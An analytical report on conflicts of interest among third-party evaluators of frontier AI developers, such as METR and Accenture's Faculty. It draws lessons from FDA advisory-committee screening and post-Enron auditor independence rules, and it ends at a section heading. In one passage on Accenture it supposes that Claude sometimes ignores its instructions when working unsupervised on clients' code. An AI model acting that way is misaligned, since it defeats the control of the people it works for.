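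Some critics of secrecy would settle for less than Cotra wants. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wished for fewer redactions in the November assessment but accepted them if the alternative was not getting it at all. He suggested that Congress subpoena the rest. Another evaluator could also read the unredacted version in confidence and say whether it agreed with METR. Either approach would let others check METR's judgment without informing Anthropic's rivals, provided that nobody leaked. But they would do little for Cotra's other two aims, since developers and outside scientists would learn only that another group had reviewed the assessment.

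Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, also discusses a much more radical kind of openness. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes that the United States and China regulate frontier AI together and let each other see all AI research. If either side disliked what it saw, they could agree to ban it. McCandlish's objection would be much weaker under this deal, because a rival that learned how to go faster might not be allowed to. Without such a deal, a developer that published its training methods would mostly be helping competitors that kept theirs secret.

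## Conflicts of interest in a small field

When a developer redacts the evidence behind a report, readers have to rely more on the evaluator's judgment, so they have more reason to ask what the evaluator stands to gain or lose. A conflict of interest is a tie, usually financial or personal, that could bias an evaluator's judgment of a developer, but it isn't proof of bias. Keller might own shares in a developer and still grade its model harshly, but outsiders couldn't tell whether the shares had influenced her. Evaluators therefore need rules about owning shares, even when there is no evidence of bias.

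### Eight kinds of tie

METR relies mainly on one broad test for conflicts of interest among its staff. Staff write down the details of any potential conflict and what the person concerned contributed to the work, then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read all this would have "materially less trust" in the assessment (METR's conflict policy, quoted in Bak-Coleman, 2026, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*). METR tries to remove conflicts where it can and discloses the rest in its reports. It also has fixed rules about money.

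Anthropic published its own criteria in October 2026. It wants evaluators who hold no equity in the company they evaluate and don't depend on it financially or operationally. The table shows how both sets of rules apply to Keller, who is checking a developer's virology safeguards.

| Tie | Keller's version | METR's rules | Anthropic's criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity | She owns shares in the developer | Reasonable-person test | Not allowed |
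| Contract income | It paid her to red-team a model last spring | Reasonable-person test | Not allowed if she depends on the money |
| Past employment | She left its safety team a year ago | Reasonable-person test | A problem if she kept her shares |
| Hoped-for employment | She has not answered its job offer | Reasonable-person test | Unclear |
| Funding | It pays for the evaluator she works for | No money from AI companies, and no donations from frontier companies' employees | Not allowed if the evaluator depends on it |
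| Free computing credits | Her team uses its best model for nothing | METR accepts them and says so | Not allowed if the evaluator depends on them |
| Friendship or family | Her flatmate works there | Reasonable-person test | Neither equity nor dependence |
| Work for a rival | She grades answers for a competitor | Reasonable-person test | Neither equity nor dependence |

METR's test can catch any of these ties, but METR's staff have to guess how strangers would feel about colleagues they know and probably like. Anthropic's ban on equity is much easier to apply, but even it needs some qualifications now that Anthropic is a public company, because Keller's pension fund may own a few of its shares.

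A pending job offer is probably a stronger incentive than a past job with the same salary, because the developer can withdraw the offer if it dislikes Keller's report but can't take back wages it paid her three years ago. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations, AEF-1, is weak on this point. An evaluator that follows it states whether any staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work" for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman points out that someone who left the developer last month, or is considering its job offer, can truthfully answer no.

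One evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and the answer on the AEF-1 checklist was still no. METR disclosed the talks, which is how Bak-Coleman found them. But Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from this assessment, so readers had less than usual to check METR's judgment against. Taking the evaluator off the project would have been safer, if METR had a replacement.

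Journals usually ask about recent competing interests as well as current ones. *PNAS*, a scientific journal, treats those from the previous 48 months as relevant. Bak-Coleman gives two examples that would probably count under such a rule. A researcher left OpenAI for METR and then worked on METR's pilot assessment of four developers, including OpenAI, but the checklist for that report didn't mention the OpenAI job. Another researcher consulted for OpenAI on AI persuasion and contributed to the system card for its GPT-4o model. He later co-wrote a report by Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, on tests of the same model.

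AEF-1 also prohibits a developer from controlling the evaluator that assesses it, but does not prohibit the developer's rivals from doing so. In November 2026 OpenAI chose Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose it but does not disqualify Goodfire. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire.

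Two American heart associations have a stricter rule for the panels that write their treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to the maker of a competing drug may join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations. An AI evaluator could copy this by letting Keller explain the virology while someone else decides whether the safeguards are good enough. The evaluator would still have to stop her from carrying one developer's secrets to another.

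### How quickly the pool shrinks

Suppose a field has N specialists and a share q of them are able and willing to check AI models. If one developer has contracts with a share c of these N·q possible checkers, N·q·(1−c) have no contract with that developer. If m developers each contract the same share at random, a given checker has no contract with any of them with probability (1−c)^m, so on average N·q·(1−c)^m checkers have no contract with any developer.

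In an invented example, 200 of 400 virologists are able and willing to check developers' work, and six developers each independently contract 15% of those 200. Any one developer then leaves 170 virologists without a contract, but only about 75 have no contract with any of the six. If one in four of those 75 would accept public pay, about 19 remain.

Developers don't choose at random, though, and the number of experts without ties to any developer depends heavily on how much those choices overlap. If all six developers hire the same 30 people, the other 170 have no ties. If no two developers hire the same person, they hire 180 people in total and only 20 have no ties.

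| How the six developers hire | Free of one developer | Free of all six | Free of all six and willing to accept public pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| They all hire the same people | 170 | 170 | About 43 |
| Each hires at random | 170 | About 75 | About 19 |
| No two hire the same person | 170 | 20 | 5 |

This is another drawback of exclusive contracts. A clause that bars Keller from working for her client's rivals pushes the field towards the bottom row, because each developer then has to find its own virologists. Overlapping hiring leaves far more people free, but if all six developers want the same 30 virologists, those 30 are probably the best, and the other 170 may include nobody who can judge the hardest questions.

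A rule that looks back several years shrinks the pool much faster. Suppose each developer contracts a new random 15% every year and evaluators adopt the 48-month rule. After four years, about 104 of the 200 would have no recent tie to a given developer, but only about four would have none to any of the six. On average, one of those four would accept public pay. The real decline would be slower because developers rehire people they like. Even so, in a small field, a strict rule about rivals, such as the FRONTIER Act's demand for independence from the whole AI industry, could leave a verifier with almost nobody to hire.

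If evaluators ignored small contracts, and two-thirds of all contracts were for a few hours of grading, c would fall from 15% to 5%. About 147 people would then count as free of all six developers in a single year, nearly twice as many as before. To apply this exemption, though, an evaluator would need to know whom people had worked for, which Keller often can't say.

### The case against METR's independence

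In September 2026 Dario Amodei compared embedded evaluators such as METR to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges thought the comparison badly wrong. Bank supervisors work for the government and, unlike METR, can get people punished. Gyges also objected to METR's small staff and revocable access, but most of all to its social ties.

METR had already disclosed, in a passage that Gyges quotes, that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some AI lab staff. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the standards for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated. Gyges would apply the same standard to the evaluator's managers, since they control the careers of the people doing the work.

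Curi (2026) reports more ties of this kind in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*. One of the lead outside investigators of OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. An Anthropic employee had also recently left for METR. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier labs are well suited to judge what models can do. That explains why the ties are common, but readers still need to know about them.

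Gyges also traces some of METR's money back towards Anthropic. Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. It funded the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit from which METR split off. METR seems to have mostly cut that tie, but its recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at RAND, a research institute, which Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to reach METR, but concedes there is no proof.

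Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and now works at the company. Fortune (2025) reported that he was working on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of powerful models. METR reviews the risk reports Anthropic produces under that policy.

Bak-Coleman makes a similar argument about the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve member organisations. Many of them grew with money from donors connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its resources. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. He asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluator was called "Cleaner Futures". He expects the reply that some donors have given their shares to charity and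 some staff have sold theirs, but he answers that public trust depends on the whole arrangement, however honest the individuals are.

These are reasonable grounds for suspicion, but some are much stronger than others. The money is a fairly weak one. METR's other donors include The Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the UK AI Security Institute, and Barnes has said she could raise as much as METR needs. METR can therefore risk annoying a donor whose wealth comes from Anthropic. It also bans donations from frontier developers' employees, so a developer's staff cannot donate to the organisation that checks their employer's work.

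METR's free use of developers' models is harder to defend. Gyges values it at millions of dollars and notes that model access is the companies' main product. Free access is a subsidy when METR uses the models for general research and engineering, but not when it tests a developer's own model, because the test requires access. METR could remove much of this conflict by paying the normal price for all uses except testing the donor's models.

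Unlike METR, Apollo Research asks developers for a fair market fee, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses work if the fee depends on the result, takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and removes anyone with a financial interest in a developer from that developer's evaluation. METR's ban on payment is stricter because it prevents developers from pressuring the evaluator by threatening to stop paying.

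METR's safeguards do much less about conflicts that arise from friendships and careers, since its main remedy is disclosure. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly. This would be cheap, and METR's staff would no longer have to guess what a reasonable outsider thinks of them.

In November METR publicly took a less reassuring view of Anthropic's early warning threshold than Anthropic did. This is some evidence that friendship doesn't dictate METR's conclusions, but it is not conclusive, because outsiders can't see the criticisms METR's staff decided weren't worth making.

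How much independence METR needs depends on its role. If it publishes evidence that others can check, it doesn't need to be as independent of the company it studies as an accountant would be, which is another advantage of Cotra's proposal to make evidence about risk public. But certifying whether Anthropic has kept its promises, mostly on evidence that nobody else can see, requires that independence, and METR lacks it. Gyges's objections are therefore stronger against Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors than against METR's work as a source of evidence.

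### Anthropic's deal with Accenture

Some White House officials and AI executives think the existing safety groups are too close to the top AI companies, according to Curi. One alternative is to use ordinary businesses. On September 18, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would work with the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes red-teaming models, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

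That is $200 million a year from each side, while the 27 people in the earlier staffing estimate would cost at most $13.6 million a year. Some of Accenture's and Anthropic's money will presumably go on computing and training, but the sum is still very large for this field. On paper, it would resolve Gyges's complaint about staffing. It also creates another rich employer competing for the evaluation scientists whom METR can't find, so some of the new staff could come from other evaluators.

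Accenture is unlikely to share METR's social circle, but it has much closer commercial ties to Anthropic than METR does. In December 2025 the two companies formed a joint business group to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude and to place engineers who know it in clients' businesses, TechInformed reported. They also agreed to make Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, available to tens of thousands of Accenture's developers. Accenture is now the tool's largest user, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic also said the two would jointly invest in a centre inside Accenture to design new products around Claude.

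Suppose Faculty's team discovers that Claude sometimes ignores its instructions when working unsupervised on clients' code. Accenture's consultants have been recommending Claude to those clients. If Faculty publishes the finding, some clients may cancel their projects, and others may ask why Accenture recommended the product. Publishing could therefore lose Accenture money even if Anthropic never complained.

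Accenture also has a good reason to look for faults in Claude, because it is a large customer whose developers use Claude every day and it benefits if Anthropic fixes them. But a customer can get most of that benefit by reporting faults to Anthropic privately, whereas the public needs an evaluator that will publish them.

Accenture's other ties make its incentives hard to predict. It announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). That makes Accenture less dependent on Claude, but the firm evaluating Anthropic also does business with Anthropic's main rival. In May 2026 Anthropic and several investors launched a company, with about $1.5 billion in committed capital, that competes directly with the largest consulting firms, Fortune (2026) reported. Accenture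 might be harsher on Anthropic as a competitor or more careful to keep it happy as a partner. Readers of Accenture's reports couldn't tell which, and the two pressures won't necessarily cancel out.

Accenture could plausibly meet Anthropic's criteria for independence, because it is too big to depend on the evaluation money and could move its developers to another company's tools, though at some cost. It would probably fail METR's test, because most reasonable people would trust a safety report less if its author also sold the product. The jointly funded centre would also make it hard for Accenture to meet Apollo's rule against taking investments from a developer outside an evaluation contract.

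According to Stanciuc, Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better, but that it would pay for the work directly because neither exists yet. It also acknowledged that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report their findings. Anthropic deserves credit for admitting these problems, but developers could create a pool without waiting for a government, as a plan published by Tech Policy Press recommends.

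The lack of a pooled fund explains why Anthropic is paying its evaluator, but not why it chose one of its biggest customers. Even if the money came from a fund, Accenture would still be selling Claude. Accenture could address this conflict by stopping Faculty's evaluators from earning anything from Claude sales and publishing how much the rest of the firm earns from them.

Anthropic is also working with METR and SecureBio, whose conflicts of interest differ from Accenture's. METR is socially close to Anthropic but doesn't sell its products, while Accenture sells them and probably has fewer social ties to the company. If METR and Accenture separately examined the same safeguards and reached the same conclusion, readers could trust it more than either report alone. But both need Anthropic's permission to examine its safeguards again, so readers would still have to allow for that shared source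 of bias.

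## How drug regulators find advisers without conflicts

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has struggled for decades to find experts without conflicts. When it is unsure about a drug, it can ask one of its advisory committees, panels of outside specialists who discuss the evidence in public and often vote. The FDA can decide against the vote. In 2008, FDA staff and former committee members told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that the FDA and drug companies wanted the same leading experts. McComas et al. (2005) had called this recruiting problem the "shared pool" dilemma.

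### How the FDA screens an adviser

If the FDA invited Keller to a meeting about a new antiviral drug, she would become a part-time government employee. Federal law would then generally bar her from taking part if the meeting could affect her finances or those of her spouse or children. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) describes how the FDA applies this rule.

Keller first fills in a confidential form, disclosing any investments, jobs, consulting, grants and contracts linked to the topic of the meeting, including those still under negotiation. If the drug's maker had offered her a job and she had not yet replied, she would have to say so. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard doesn't require this.

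FDA staff then look for two kinds of problem. Keller has a financial conflict if the meeting could affect her financial interests. She has an "appearance issue" if a reasonable person might doubt her impartiality, for instance because a close friend works for the drug's maker. In either case, the FDA must recuse her (exclude her from the meeting) or give her formal permission to take part.

For a financial conflict, that permission is a waiver. The FDA can grant one if the interest is so small that it probably won't affect her advice, or if the committee's need for her outweighs the conflict. It normally has to publish the type and size of the interest, and its reasons for the waiver, at least 15 days before the meeting. For a meeting in January 2025, it granted a waiver to a member who owned stock worth between $25,000 and $50,000 in two competing firms. It noted that the stock made up less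 than 5% of the member's investments outside real estate. Ethics rules keep the FDA's permissions for appearance issues confidential.

Few invitations lead to a recusal or a waiver. Excluding opioid meetings, the FDA's drug committees made 2,566 invitations between June 2018 and September 2024, which led to 123 recusals and 51 waivers. The cancer committee accounted for nearly half of the recusals and waivers but only about a quarter of the invitations.

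This system depends heavily on members' honesty, since FDA staff rely on what members disclose and don't check other sources. Outsiders also can't see how staff judge financial conflicts. In 2008 the FDA introduced a ten-step test to replace one that its staff had found too complex and discretionary. GAO found that the FDA withdrew the new test in 2019 to update it and had not published a replacement by March 2026, although a 2012 law required guidance on the subject.

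### The cap on waivers and the empty seats

In 2007 Congress capped the share of committee places that the FDA could fill using waivers. Under the law, as published by the Government Publishing Office, the cap for fiscal 2008 was 95% of the fiscal 2007 share, and it fell each year to 75% of that share in fiscal 2012. Congress removed the cap from October 2012, the start of fiscal 2013.

People who wanted looser rules argued that strict ones made it hard to fill committees. The vacancy figures don't give them much support:

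| Fiscal year | Highest waiver rate allowed, compared with 2007 | Vacant committee seats |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 95% | 35% |
| 2009 | 90% | 33% |
| 2011 | 80% | 23% |
| 2012 | 75% | Up to 24% |
| 2013 | No cap | 14% |
| 2016 | No cap | 11% |

The first and last figures come from a report to Congress by the FDA (2017). Those for 2009 and 2011 come from a letter by the Project On Government Oversight (2011), a watchdog group. The other two are from Pink Sheet's *Conflict of Interest Reform* and *CDER Advisory Panel Vacancies Remain High As Overall FDA Rates Improve*.

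Vacancies fell by about a third while the cap on waivers was tightening, then fell sharply in the first year without it. Better recruiting is a more likely explanation for the sharp fall than the end of the cap. The 2007 law had also told the FDA to look for candidates at universities, professional societies and patient groups. The FDA never came close to the cap. In 2010 it could have granted waivers to about 13% of participants, and it granted them to fewer than 5%. It also didn't fill the seats with conflicted experts once the cap had gone, since waivers stayed at 1% or less through fiscal 2016.

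Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, told Congress in 2011 that the agency had delayed some meetings because financial checks ruled out people it had nominated. The Project On Government Oversight replied that her complaint didn't fit the FDA's own figures. They could both be right, because the FDA could lose few candidates on average but many for particular meetings. In fiscal 2016 the FDA contacted 1,770 people and lost 91 of them to potential conflicts. For one May 2016 meeting on devices for the heart and circulation, it lost 14 of 34.

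That year the FDA lost 638 of the 1,770 people for reasons other than conflicts, seven times as many as it lost to conflicts. Some of them may have had conflicts but said they were busy because that was easier. Even so, better meeting dates and earlier invitations would probably have done more to fill committees than looser conflict rules.

### Financial ties and votes

Screening advisers for conflicts is worthwhile only if their ties affect their advice. Lurie, Almeida and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, studied 221 meetings of the FDA's drug committees from 2001 to 2004. At least one adviser had declared a conflict at 73% of the meetings, but the FDA rarely recused anyone.

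To see whether these conflicts affected the votes, they took one yes-or-no question from each of 76 meetings about specific products and recounted the votes without the conflicted advisers. In the 43 meetings where an adviser had a conflict, the recount made the margin less favourable to the drug in 31, more favourable in 8, and no different in 4. It never changed the result from favourable to unfavourable or the reverse.

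The 31 meetings are weaker evidence of bias than they seem, because many committees were unanimously in favour, and removing three people from a unanimous vote cuts the margin by three even if they had no bias. Comparing individual votes is more informative. Advisers with any conflict were 10% more likely to vote for the drug than their colleagues without one. The effect came from people with ties to the drug maker's competitors, who were 20% more likely to support it. Only 11 meetings allowed a comparison for ties to the maker itself, too few to draw a conclusion.

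Conflicts can still change the result of a vote. At a meeting on three painkillers in 2005, outside the study period, advisers who had taken consulting fees from at least one of the makers cast 93% of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56% for advisers without conflicts. Without the conflicted members, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) used far more data, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 advisers at 379 meetings from 1997 to 2011. Pham-Kanter separated advisers who had ties only to the sponsor (the company whose drug was under review) from those who also had ties to its competitors. The percentages below convert her odds ratios, assuming a question on which half of the advisers without ties voted for the sponsor.

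| Adviser's ties | Odds of a vote for the sponsor, compared with no ties | Share voting for the sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| Sponsor and competitors | 1.16 (not statistically significant) | 54% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 60% |
| Seat on an advisory board for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 83% |

Advisers who owned part of the sponsor or gave paid talks for it alone were also more likely to vote in its favour, according to Milbank Quarterly's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2016). But advisers who took honoraria from both the sponsor and its competitors were less likely to support the sponsor than advisers with no ties.

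The evidence that a second client cancels out the first one's influence is thin, because the study's p-values imply that the gap between 1.49 and 1.16 could easily be due to chance. Companies also choose their advisers, so a drug maker might invite a scientist onto its board because she already likes its approach. In that case, she would have voted for the drug without the money.

*Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (2026), a systematic review of 18 studies, found mixed evidence that committee members' conflicts affect their votes. The evidence was much more consistent for members of the public who speak at the meetings, whom the FDA does not screen. Speakers with financial conflicts had three to six times the odds of testifying favourably. Selection probably explains part of this, because drug companies sometimes pay for patients to travel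 to meetings, and patients whom the drug has helped are more likely to make the trip.

Kyle reports in a seminar abstract that advisers with ties to industry were more likely to vote for a drug but were also more skilled. If that is right, removing them reduces both bias and expertise, and whether the committee gives better advice depends on who replaces them.

### The search for equally good replacements

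The FDA hired a consulting firm, Eastern Research Group, to find out whether such replacements existed. *Measuring Conflict of Interest and Expertise on FDA Advisory Committees* (Ackerley, Eyraud and Mazzotta, 2007) first scored 124 standing committee members on their years of experience, publications and citations. Members with conflict-of-interest waivers averaged 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.31 for the rest. That difference is equivalent to about 14 more years of experience or 260 more publications. It doesn't prove that members with waivers knew more about the drug they were reviewing, and the scores were not significantly related to the amount of money involved.

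Next, they looked for substitutes for 17 members who had received waivers for four meetings. In about 88 hours they found 70 scientists, most of whom scored at least as well as the average member with a waiver. They then searched the candidates' published papers and found 30 who had stated that they had no financial conflicts. In principle, these 30 could have replaced the conflicted members in every field except pharmacology.

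The same search could also miss conflicts. When the FDA ran it on the 17 members it already knew had conflicts, it found that three had stated in print that they had none. Ackerley and colleagues concluded that the FDA's ability to create panels without conflicts was "speculative" and that trying would cost more and could delay decisions. They had not contacted any of the 70 candidates.

Their figures allow a rough estimate of how many replacements were available. The search found direct or indirect ties to industry for 13 of the 17 conflicted members. If it detected the same share of conflicted people among the 70 candidates, the 37 it found imply about 48, leaving 22 without conflicts. If 36% of those declined for other reasons, as in fiscal 2016, 14 would remain for 17 seats. Another week or two of searching might have found the other three.

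FDAnews' *FDA Can Find Unconflicted Advisory Committee Members, Groups Say* (2007) reported that several public interest groups had reanalysed the data and told the FDA it could easily find qualified people. The Project On Government Oversight later pointed to a survey in which almost half of academic researchers had no relationship with industry. In 2012 the Union of Concerned Scientists nominated more than 60 scientists for vacant seats, according to RAPS's *Group Nominates More Than 60 Scientists to Fill Advisory Committee Vacancies* (2012).

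In fiscal 2016 the FDA received 507 nominations but judged only 173 of the nominees both qualified and willing to serve. The critics were probably right about large fields such as neurology, where Ackerley and colleagues found ten apparently unconflicted candidates for five places, but the FDA had a better case in narrow specialties.

### Fewer meetings since 2025

In April 2025 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, announced that the agency would limit drug company employees from serving on its advisory committees, to "restore impeccable integrity", according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. This probably had little effect on votes, because industry representatives on some committees, such as those on opioids, already couldn't vote.

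FDA committees met on 41 days in 2024 and 15 in 2025, according to Public Citizen, a consumer group. The government also abolished four of the committees. According to analysts cited by BioSpace, the FDA decided in September 2025 to phase out meetings on individual drug applications, which it considered time-consuming.

The FDA has also begun to hold "expert panels", which its officials say are not subject to the law on advisory committees. It held five in 2025. Public Citizen complains in its publication Worst Pills, Best Pills that the FDA's leaders handpick the members and pay too little attention to their conflicts. A regulator that finds its conflict rules inconvenient may be able to get its advice elsewhere instead of changing them.

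In March 2026, GAO recommended that the FDA set a date for issuing its missing guidance and, until then, publish how it judges conflicts. The health department agreed. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) says that the FDA has paid less attention to committee members who represent patients and consumers, some of whom have ties to groups that drug companies fund.

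### What AI evaluators can borrow

AI evaluators could copy the FDA's waiver almost unchanged. If an evaluator needed Keller for an audit and she owned a few shares in the developer, it could publish the size of her holding before the audit started, explain why no other expert was suitable, and list the decisions she would stay out of. METR already discloses conflicts in its reports, but disclosing them before the work begins would give readers time to suggest a replacement.

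The FDA's form would work less well for AI experts. An antiviral researcher usually knows which drug company paid her, but Keller may not know which developer bought her grading guides. A federal database also records payments from drug and device companies to US physicians, according to Milbank Quarterly, so outsiders can check what an adviser has disclosed. Vendors would have to supply a similar record of AI data work.

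The dispute over replacements also suggests that AI evaluators should record how many experts turn them down, and why. If most of the virologists they approach are too busy, relaxing the conflict rules won't help much. The FDA's experience is fairly encouraging for recruiting biologists, because universities employ many people with the right training and no ties to AI developers. It is a much weaker guide to recruiting evaluation scientists, who often learn their trade at a developer.

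Drug advisers have much better access to evidence than AI evaluators do. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States has to submit its evidence to the FDA, and it can't withhold the file because it dislikes someone on the committee. If Keller votes against the drug, she may lose future consulting work, but the next committee will still get the company's evidence. An AI evaluator can't be sure of getting access to a developer's next model, even if it removed every shareholder from its staff. The European Commission can demand access to models and appoint its own experts, which puts it in a position much closer to the FDA's.

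Committees also dilute bias better than a small team can. About 16 people attended the average FDA committee meeting in fiscal 2016, while a team of AI evaluators may have only a handful of members, so one biased person could change its conclusion. Committee members also vote individually and on the record, so researchers can check their votes for bias. AI evaluators usually publish one joint verdict, so nobody could repeat Pham-Kanter's study on them. Publishing each evaluator's own estimate would fix this, but evaluators hoping to work for the developer might then become more cautious.

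Contracts that ban work for rivals shrink the pool of experts without ties, and they limit those who have ties to a single developer. Pham-Kanter found that this pattern was associated with favourable votes. If that result holds for AI, an evaluator that had to use someone with ties would do better to choose a virologist who had worked for several developers than one who had worked only for the developer under audit.

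But ties to several AI developers may not balance each other as well as ties to several drug companies. If the FDA approves a new drug, competing drugs may lose sales, so an adviser with ties to both sides has something to lose either way. But if an evaluator finds one AI developer's safeguards too weak, the other developers may expect the same treatment. Keller could work for all six, favour none of them, and still be too lenient with the whole industry. Lurie and colleagues' odd finding that advisers with ties to competitors were more likely to support a drug would fit this kind of sympathy for an industry as a whole.

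## How financial audit rules keep auditors independent

A financial auditor works for the company whose accounts she checks, unlike an adviser on an FDA committee, who works for the government while she judges a drug. The company can replace the auditor if it dislikes the result. Illinois's AI audit law has the same weakness, since each developer will hire its own auditor.

Large companies also have very few auditors to choose from. Mergers and the collapse of Arthur Andersen in 2002 cut the number of firms that could audit a big multinational from eight to the Big Four: Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC. According to GAO's *Public Accounting Firms* (2003), the Big Four's clients made 99% of sales by US public companies.

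### The US rules after Enron

Andersen had audited Enron, an energy company that went bankrupt in 2001 after an accounting fraud. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (*Public Law 107-204*, 2002).

The act bans audit firms from selling certain services to companies they audit, including bookkeeping, designing financial computer systems, valuing assets and running internal audits. Otherwise the auditor might have to check its own firm's work, or might overlook a problem to protect a bigger contract. Some experts told GAO that in the 1980s and 1990s, firms had sold audits cheaply to win more profitable consulting work. Firms may still give tax advice to companies they audit if it is approved in advance, and may sell any service to companies they don't audit.

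GAO reviewed the evidence on whether side services bias auditors and found it mixed. One study found no significant link between consulting fees and an auditor's willingness to warn that a client might fail. Another suggested that the fees made financial reports less credible, and a third cast doubt on that result.

The act also requires the lead partner on an audit and the partner who reviews the work to step aside after five years in a row. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, put the act into practice in *Strengthening the Commission's Requirements Regarding Auditor Independence*, which limits partners to five or seven years, depending on their role. The audit firm itself can stay indefinitely. Congress considered making companies change firms as well, but only ordered a study of the idea.

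A one-year cooling-off rule applies when an auditor joins a client in one of a few senior posts, such as chief executive, finance chief or controller. Suppose an accountant works on an oil company's audit until March 2026 and becomes its finance chief in June. If the next audit begins in January 2027, her old firm can't do it, because she worked on the company's audit within the previous year. She can still take the job, but the company has to find another auditor.

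Companies listed on a stock exchange must also have an audit committee, made up of directors who take no consulting fees from the company. The committee hires the auditor, sets its pay and settles disagreements between the auditor and management. The company still pays the auditor, but the finance chief is no longer supposed to control the money. In practice, finance chiefs may still have a lot of influence. Oxera's *Competition and choice in the UK audit market* (2006), a study for the British government and the UK's audit regulator, found that they did in Britain, where audit committees also had the leading role.

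Finally, the act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit corporation that checks the auditors. Under the amended *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, the board inspects firms with more than 100 public-company clients every year and smaller firms at least every three years. Inspectors choose some of a firm's audits and read the working papers, which firms must keep for at least seven years. The public sees only part of each inspection report.

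### A company with no auditor left to hire

GAO's 2003 study described a hypothetical oil company that wanted to change auditors. One Big Four firm already audited it, a second ran its internal audit, and a third didn't bid because it focused on small companies in that industry. That left the company with one realistic choice.

It takes only a little more consulting to remove the last choice. Suppose a large bank wants to replace firm A:

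| Firm | What it does for the bank | Can it take over the audit? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Audits the accounts | The bank wants to replace it |
| B | Runs the internal audit | Not while it does this |
| C | Designs the new accounting system | Not while it does this |
| D | Values complicated loans | Not while it does this |

The bank could end one of these contracts, but firm C may be halfway through a two-year project, and a new internal auditor would need months to learn the business. Until then the bank has to keep firm A. Oxera found that a few of the 100 largest companies on the London Stock Exchange, mainly banks, had no effective choice of auditor in the short run, partly because of independence rules.

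The same rule is much more likely to leave a company with no alternative auditor in a small market. Suppose each alternative firm has a chance p of doing banned work for the company, independently of the others. With n alternatives, the chance that the company can't hire any of them is pⁿ. If p is 50%, that chance is 0.8% with seven alternatives, as in the days of the Big Eight, and 12.5% with three. If one of the three doesn't serve the company's industry, the chance rises to 25%.

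Large companies buy a lot of consulting from the same firms. GAO's *Audits of Public Companies* (2008) found that 96% of them used at least one of the Big Four for work other than their audit, although not all of that work was banned for auditors. About 57% said they had too few auditors to choose from. Officials at a few companies told GAO that they avoided giving banned work to at least one of the four, in case they needed a new auditor. Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, advises companies to do something similar in *Audit market and competition developments* (2025).

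An AI developer could do the same by keeping one or two competent evaluators out of its consulting and data contracts. This would be harder for a developer than for a bank, because data vendors often keep the client's name secret.

Smaller audit firms still audit few of the largest companies. In Britain, firms outside the Big Four did 13% of the audits of the 350 largest listed companies in 2024, up from 6% in 2020, but earned only 2% of the fees. The 29 of these companies that changed auditors in 2024 all moved from one Big Four firm to another. In GAO's 2008 survey, more than 70% of smaller American firms weren't trying to win large clients. The obstacle to growth they cited most often was finding staff, a problem METR also faces.

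Smaller audit firms did much better with simpler clients. Among US public companies with under $100 million in revenue, the share using the Big Four fell from 44% in 2002 to 22% in 2006. The big firms were short of staff, so they dropped some small clients and raised prices for others. Something similar could happen in AI if new evaluators begin with routine compliance audits and leave the hardest assessments to METR.

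The effect of concentration on prices is less clear. Oxera estimated that the 1998 merger that created PwC raised audit fees by about 8% across the British market and 12% for the merged firm's own clients. GAO used a statistical model and attributed later fee increases in the United States to other causes, such as the extra work that the new law required.

Concentration also makes auditors hard to punish. Oxera warned that if one of the four firms closed, regulators would have to make exceptions to the independence rules. A regulator therefore has a strong reason to avoid any penalty that might destroy a firm, even for serious misconduct.

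### KPMG and the stolen inspection lists

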